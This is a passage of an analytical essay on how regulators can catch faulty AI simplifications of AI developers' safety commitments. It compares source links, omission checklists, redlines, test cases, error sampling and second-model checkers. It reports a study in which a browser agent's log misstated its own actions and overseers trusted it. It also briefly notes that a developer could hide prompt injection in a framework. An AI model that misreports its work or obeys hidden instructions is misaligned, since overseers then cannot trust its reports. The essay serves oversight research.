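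The clauses also make the commitments harder to summarise. The summary "Anthropic will delay development if a model is too dangerous" leaves out the condition about competitors. An overseer who reads only that summary will expect a delay that the company may not have promised, and won't know to ask whether Anthropic believes it is in the lead, and on what evidence.

If California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers may also have an incentive to replace "will" with "may" before anyone tests the promise in court. Neither Zhu nor Stelling and colleagues show that the law has had this effect, and many of the weakenings came before SB 53 took effect, but a regulator should expect some weakening of this kind.

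## Which safeguards help an overseer catch a faulty simplification?

The safeguard with the best evidence is a link from each phrase of a simplification to the passage it came from. In one small trial, when an AI summary was wrong, readers with such links still got most questions right, while readers without them got almost all wrong. But many readers never open the links, and a link can't point to content the simplification left out. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source text. Several tools do this, though hardly anyone has tested them with overseers.

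An invented commitment shows what each safeguard can catch:

- **Source:** "The developer will pause deployment within 24 hours if an external test finds a critical capability, unless the board certifies in writing that the safeguards are adequate."
- **Simplification:** "The developer will quickly pause deployment if its own tests find a critical capability."

The simplification names the wrong tester, blurs the deadline and drops the exception.

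### Links from each phrase to the source

Phrase-level links let a reader point at "its own tests" in the simplification and see "an external test" light up in the source. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) reports a test of such links with 20 people, most of them from a patient advisory council. The participants answered questions about medical notes with GPT-4 summaries, and had links for half of the questions. When the summary contained a false or unsupported statement, they answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9.

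The researchers chose tricky questions that depended on the faulty statements, so the benefit of links in ordinary reading is probably smaller. The confidence ratings are still worrying, because people without links were wrong seven times out of eight on these questions yet were not significantly less confident than people with links.

GPT-4 also made the links, and medical experts checked 159 of them. They judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. An expert took 10 to 25 minutes to check one summary and its links, although a typical source had only about 300 words. At that pace, checking a simplification of all of SB 53 would take four to ten hours.

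In the invented example, a reader who followed the links would find the wrong tester but not the board's exception, because no phrase in the simplification links to it. The tool partly addresses this by letting the reader hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers, which would leave the exception unmarked. Kambhamettu and colleagues did not measure whether this helped anyone find an omission.

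### Do readers open the links?

In everyday use, people rarely open the sources an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries. Most of them probably wanted a quick fact, and an official with a decision to make has more reason to check the source.

People check citations more often in experiments, but still far from always. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 58% of the 197 participants who saw citations checked none. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even so, the students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any system, and were mostly very satisfied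 with the answers.

People differ widely in how often they check AI answers, and averages don't show this. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted outside sources for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Participants used the links supplied by the AI less, and the most common number opened was zero. An office that relies on links therefore needs to know which of its staff open them.

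Links that nobody opens may do harm. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite earlier research in which sources made people more confident in their answers, while checking those sources made them better at judging when to rely on the AI. In their own interviews, people complained about the effort of checking. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the usual citation, a number that links to a whole document, and proposes showing the relevant excerpt next to the answer. For a short commitment, an office could print the source sentence under each statement so that readers wouldn't have to open a link.

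### Quoting the operative words

A simplification can also quote the words with legal effect and explain the rest. For example, the developer will "pause deployment within 24 hours" if "an external test" finds a dangerous ability, "unless the board certifies in writing that the safeguards are adequate". Software can check that each quotation appears in the source, which would catch a change from "must" to "should" within a quotation.

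Quotations are also quicker for people to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had 31 people judge whether cited passages supported sentences in AI answers. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than sentences built from quotations, and some sentences with material the model had added took up to three times as long.

Quoted text is harder to use, however. Participants found answers more useful the more freely the model had rewritten the sources. For medical questions, paraphrasing alone made little difference, and answers became more useful when the model also cut and combined material. Paraphrasing alone helped more when the task was to explain something to a young child. An overseer would probably have less trouble than a child with original wording such as "certifies in writing".

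A model can quote a duty word for word and still leave out its exception by stopping before "unless". An office could require every quotation of a duty to run to the end of the sentence, but this won't catch an exception in another section.

### Lists of what is missing

An overseer who puts the source and the simplification side by side has the information needed to find an omission, but still has to search for it. In a study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, readers had both texts and did badly without links. Google's trial of simplified texts also had groups with both, but the researchers did not discuss those groups' results.

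A list of missing content can spare the overseer some of that searching. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers who use AI summaries of depositions, the sworn testimony that witnesses give before a trial. One model extracts the key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers. The tool then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and the lawyer can click through to the testimony. In the invented example, the tool would mark the board's exception as missing and the 24-hour deadline as partly present.

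Farzi and colleagues report no test with lawyers. The main difficulty is likely to be the length of the list of omissions. Their transcripts averaged about 3,760 lines, and a good summary omits most of what a witness says, so without some ranking of facts, an overseer could receive a list nearly as long as the source. They suggest letting users mark facts as vital.

A checklist written in advance keeps the list of omissions short. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, Saha and Shukla (2026) checked two organisations' written policies, each more than 350 pages long, against 1,007 security requirements from an American government standard. For each requirement, their tool finds the most relevant passages, rates whether the policies cover it fully, partly or not at all, and lists what is missing. For example, a policy might require regular reviews of who has access to a system without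 specifying who does them or how often.

The researchers compared the tool's verdicts with those of two security specialists. The scores below are F1 scores, which take both missed cases and false alarms into account, and 100% is perfect:

| Method | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges coverage without a separate search for evidence | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| Search for evidence, then one step for coverage and gaps | 64.9% | 65.4% |
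| Search for evidence, then separate steps for coverage and gaps | 88.5% | 82.3% |

The top search result alone was enough to judge a requirement in 69% of the cases that people reviewed at one organisation and 65.5% at the other. In the rest, the reviewer needed more text. An overseer would often need more text too if a simplification gave only one link per statement. For example, SB 53 covers redactions in a separate provision, which a single link could miss.

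Experts rated the tool's lists of gaps 4.3 and 4.1 out of 5 for correctness, and checking all 1,007 requirements cost about $85. But Saha and Shukla measured agreement with specialists and didn't test whether reviewers made better decisions with the tool. They also compared policies with a standard, rather than simplifications with their sources. To adapt the method, an office could check both the source and the simplification against a checklist of the commitment's parts, such as its actor, threshold, deadline and exceptions.

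### When a better display only makes people surer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about such tools. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, who checked the work of an AI agent that uses a web browser. None of the material was legal text, but the participants, like an overseer reading a simplification, had to decide from a condensed record whether something met its requirements.

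In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could see its plan, a log of its actions, short summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

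In the second study, researchers replaced the long record with three kinds of handmade summary. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that included citations, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. One participant disliked being steered by citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

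In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the original record and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
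| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when a participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when a participant missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the published averages. The new display helped people catch errors faster, but they caught no more of them. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the original display. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident than people who caught one (4.8 versus 4.2).

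The researchers suspect that the green ticks reassured participants. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if the log was wrong. A tool that puts a tick beside "Exceptions: none" could reassure an overseer in the same way. The study had 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain, but there is no sign that the new display helped people catch more errors.

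### Redlines for revised texts

A redline of a revised framework would reveal even a deletion as small as the "can or" that DeepMind removed from one of its thresholds. Software can make a redline in seconds if someone kept the old file. A developer may replace a file without changing the version number, as Meta did, so an overseer should save a copy of every framework on the day it appears.

A redline doesn't show everything a change affects. If a developer narrows the definition of "critical capability" on page 3, every duty that uses the term becomes narrower, but the redline marks only page 3. Nobody seems to have tested whether overseers understand revisions better with a redline, though several participants in the first agent study asked for a clearer display of changes to the agent's plan.

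Comparing AI summaries of the old and new versions of a commitment is a poor substitute for comparing the versions themselves. It misses any change to content that both summaries omit, and it creates false alarms when the model words an unchanged rule differently the second time.

### Test cases put to both texts

The same-decision test can also serve as a routine check, if someone who knows the source writes a few borderline cases for it. Suppose that in each of these cases the developer's own tests have found a critical capability:

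| Case | Answer from the source | Answer from the simplification |
|---|---|---|
| No external test has taken place, and the developer does not pause | no breach | breach |
| An external test agrees, and the developer pauses after three days | breach | unclear |
| An external test agrees, the board certifies the safeguards in writing, and the developer does not pause | no breach | breach |
| An external test agrees, the board does nothing, and the developer does not pause | breach | breach |

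The first three cases reveal the three faults, and the fourth shows that a faulty simplification can easily pass an obvious case. Harmless changes in wording don't affect the result, because the check depends only on the decision. The check will miss any fault that the cases don't test, so the writer should choose the cases before seeing the simplification. A writer who had already seen it would naturally write cases about the conditions it mentions.

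The method mainly requires a lawyer's time, but the office can reuse the cases whenever it changes the model or the developer revises the text. There is little direct evidence for the method. The automatic question-answering metric in the study of Quebec insurance forms did badly, but nobody had chosen its questions to be borderline.

### Judging before seeing the AI's version

Another safeguard is to make reviewers complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that works this way, built by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, for evaluating documents such as research papers and grant proposals. The tool then shows the two evaluations side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it gives the AI's reasons, excerpts from the document and the relevant guideline, and reviewers can flag mistakes.

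This should reduce the risk that a reviewer will settle on a view of the case from a summary before reading the evidence. But Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on only one research paper, and they report no trial with reviewers and no accuracy figures.

Related work suggests that comparing separate judgments catches errors. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), people choosing studies for research reviews sometimes corrected their decisions after reading a model's reasons, including in one case where both screeners had missed a relevant study. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared human and AI answers about online shops' privacy policies and traced four of the disagreements to human error, partly because statements are easy to overlook in long policies. However, comparing judgments won't reveal an exception that both the person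 and the model miss.

A reviewer who reads the whole source first saves little or no time, and saving time is usually why the office bought the tool. The office could reserve this procedure for its most serious cases and a random sample of the others.

### How many summaries does an office have to check?

A random sample can also show how often a tool fails. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

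(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 100 it could be 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean checks. If the checkers find one serious error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. At 10 to 25 minutes each, 300 checks would take 50 to 125 hours, even for short texts. The office would also have to repeat the checks after changing the model or the prompt.

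The calculation assumes that checkers recognise every serious error. Suppose 5% of a tool's summaries omit an important exception. A sample of 300 will contain about 15 such summaries. If the checkers ask only whether each statement is true, all 15 will pass, and the office will announce an error rate below 1%. The sample supports that claim for false statements but not for omissions. The Home Office's pass rule for asylum summaries carries this risk, because a summary can't fail solely for leaving out the most important facts.

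If checkers catch only a share *s* of the serious errors, the upper limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). If *s* is a quarter, 300 clean checks rule out only error rates above 4%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 1,200. An office can estimate *s* by removing an exception from each of 20 good summaries, mixing them in with the rest and counting how many the checkers catch.

Human checkers also raise false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts reviewed a sample of passages that other people had marked as errors and found nothing wrong in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. Phrase-level links would probably help here too.

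### A second AI model as checker

A second model can check every summary at little cost, but it may approve faulty ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed research manuscripts that contained 145 known errors. They detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of information taken from documents and asked a model to check it. The model approved most of the errors. It also cited specific pages as the source of two random passages that the researchers had inserted, so a page reference from an AI checker doesn't prove that the information is on that page.

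These were not the strongest models of late 2026, and newer ones probably do better, but omissions remain difficult to detect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* tested how well several automatic checkers could tell summaries with an omission from complete ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing method scored 0.64. The paper's own method, which alters the source, scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but only about 0.6 after adjustment for its reaction to harmless rewording.

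A second model helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. Suppose the summariser drops an exception in 10% of summaries and the checker normally catches 60% of these omissions. If the two err independently, 4% of summaries will still have the fault after the check. But if both models drop exceptions for the same reason, the checker may miss nearly all of the omissions. Both could also interpret "Trademarks" in its everyday sense when that is the wrong meaning, and the checker would then miss the mistake.

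Farzi and colleagues' prototype uses one Claude model to write the summaries and another to evaluate them, so this could easily happen there. Choosing a checker from another company may not be enough, because models from four companies left out exceptions at similar rates in Le's study of Vietnamese law. As with the medical notes, it seems more promising to have the checker list what the source contains before it sees the summary, so that the summary can't influence what it looks for.

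### Who should choose the summariser?

Most of these safeguards are designed for accidental mistakes. But an AI developer benefits if a regulator reads its safety framework generously, and it may offer the regulator a summary or a chatbot that answers questions about the text. The developer would then control the model, the instructions and the choice of links. Instructing the model to be brief and emphasise the main safeguards could be enough to remove the exceptions without introducing any false statements.

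The choice of model can also matter a great deal. With the same procedure and policies, Saha and Shukla's scores ranged from 32% to 89% across eight models. A company that tried several models and published the most flattering summary could truthfully say that an AI had written it. The overseer should therefore choose the model and write the instructions before seeing any results.

Even then, whoever writes the commitment still controls the source text. A company that knows a regulator uses AI can put an exception far from its rule, where a search is likely to miss it. It could also hide instructions to the model in the document (prompt injection). Zhang and colleagues included a safeguard against this in DOCUEVAL but reported no test of how well it works.

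A summary from the company is also useful because an organisation may be held responsible for misdescribing its own terms, as Air Canada was. A regulator could write its own simplification, send it to the developer and ask for a signed list of any errors or missing conditions. The developer knows the text best and would have a strong reason to point out a missing exception that it might later rely on. It would have much less reason to correct a mistake that made its promises look weaker than they are, so the regulator would still have to check for such mistakes.
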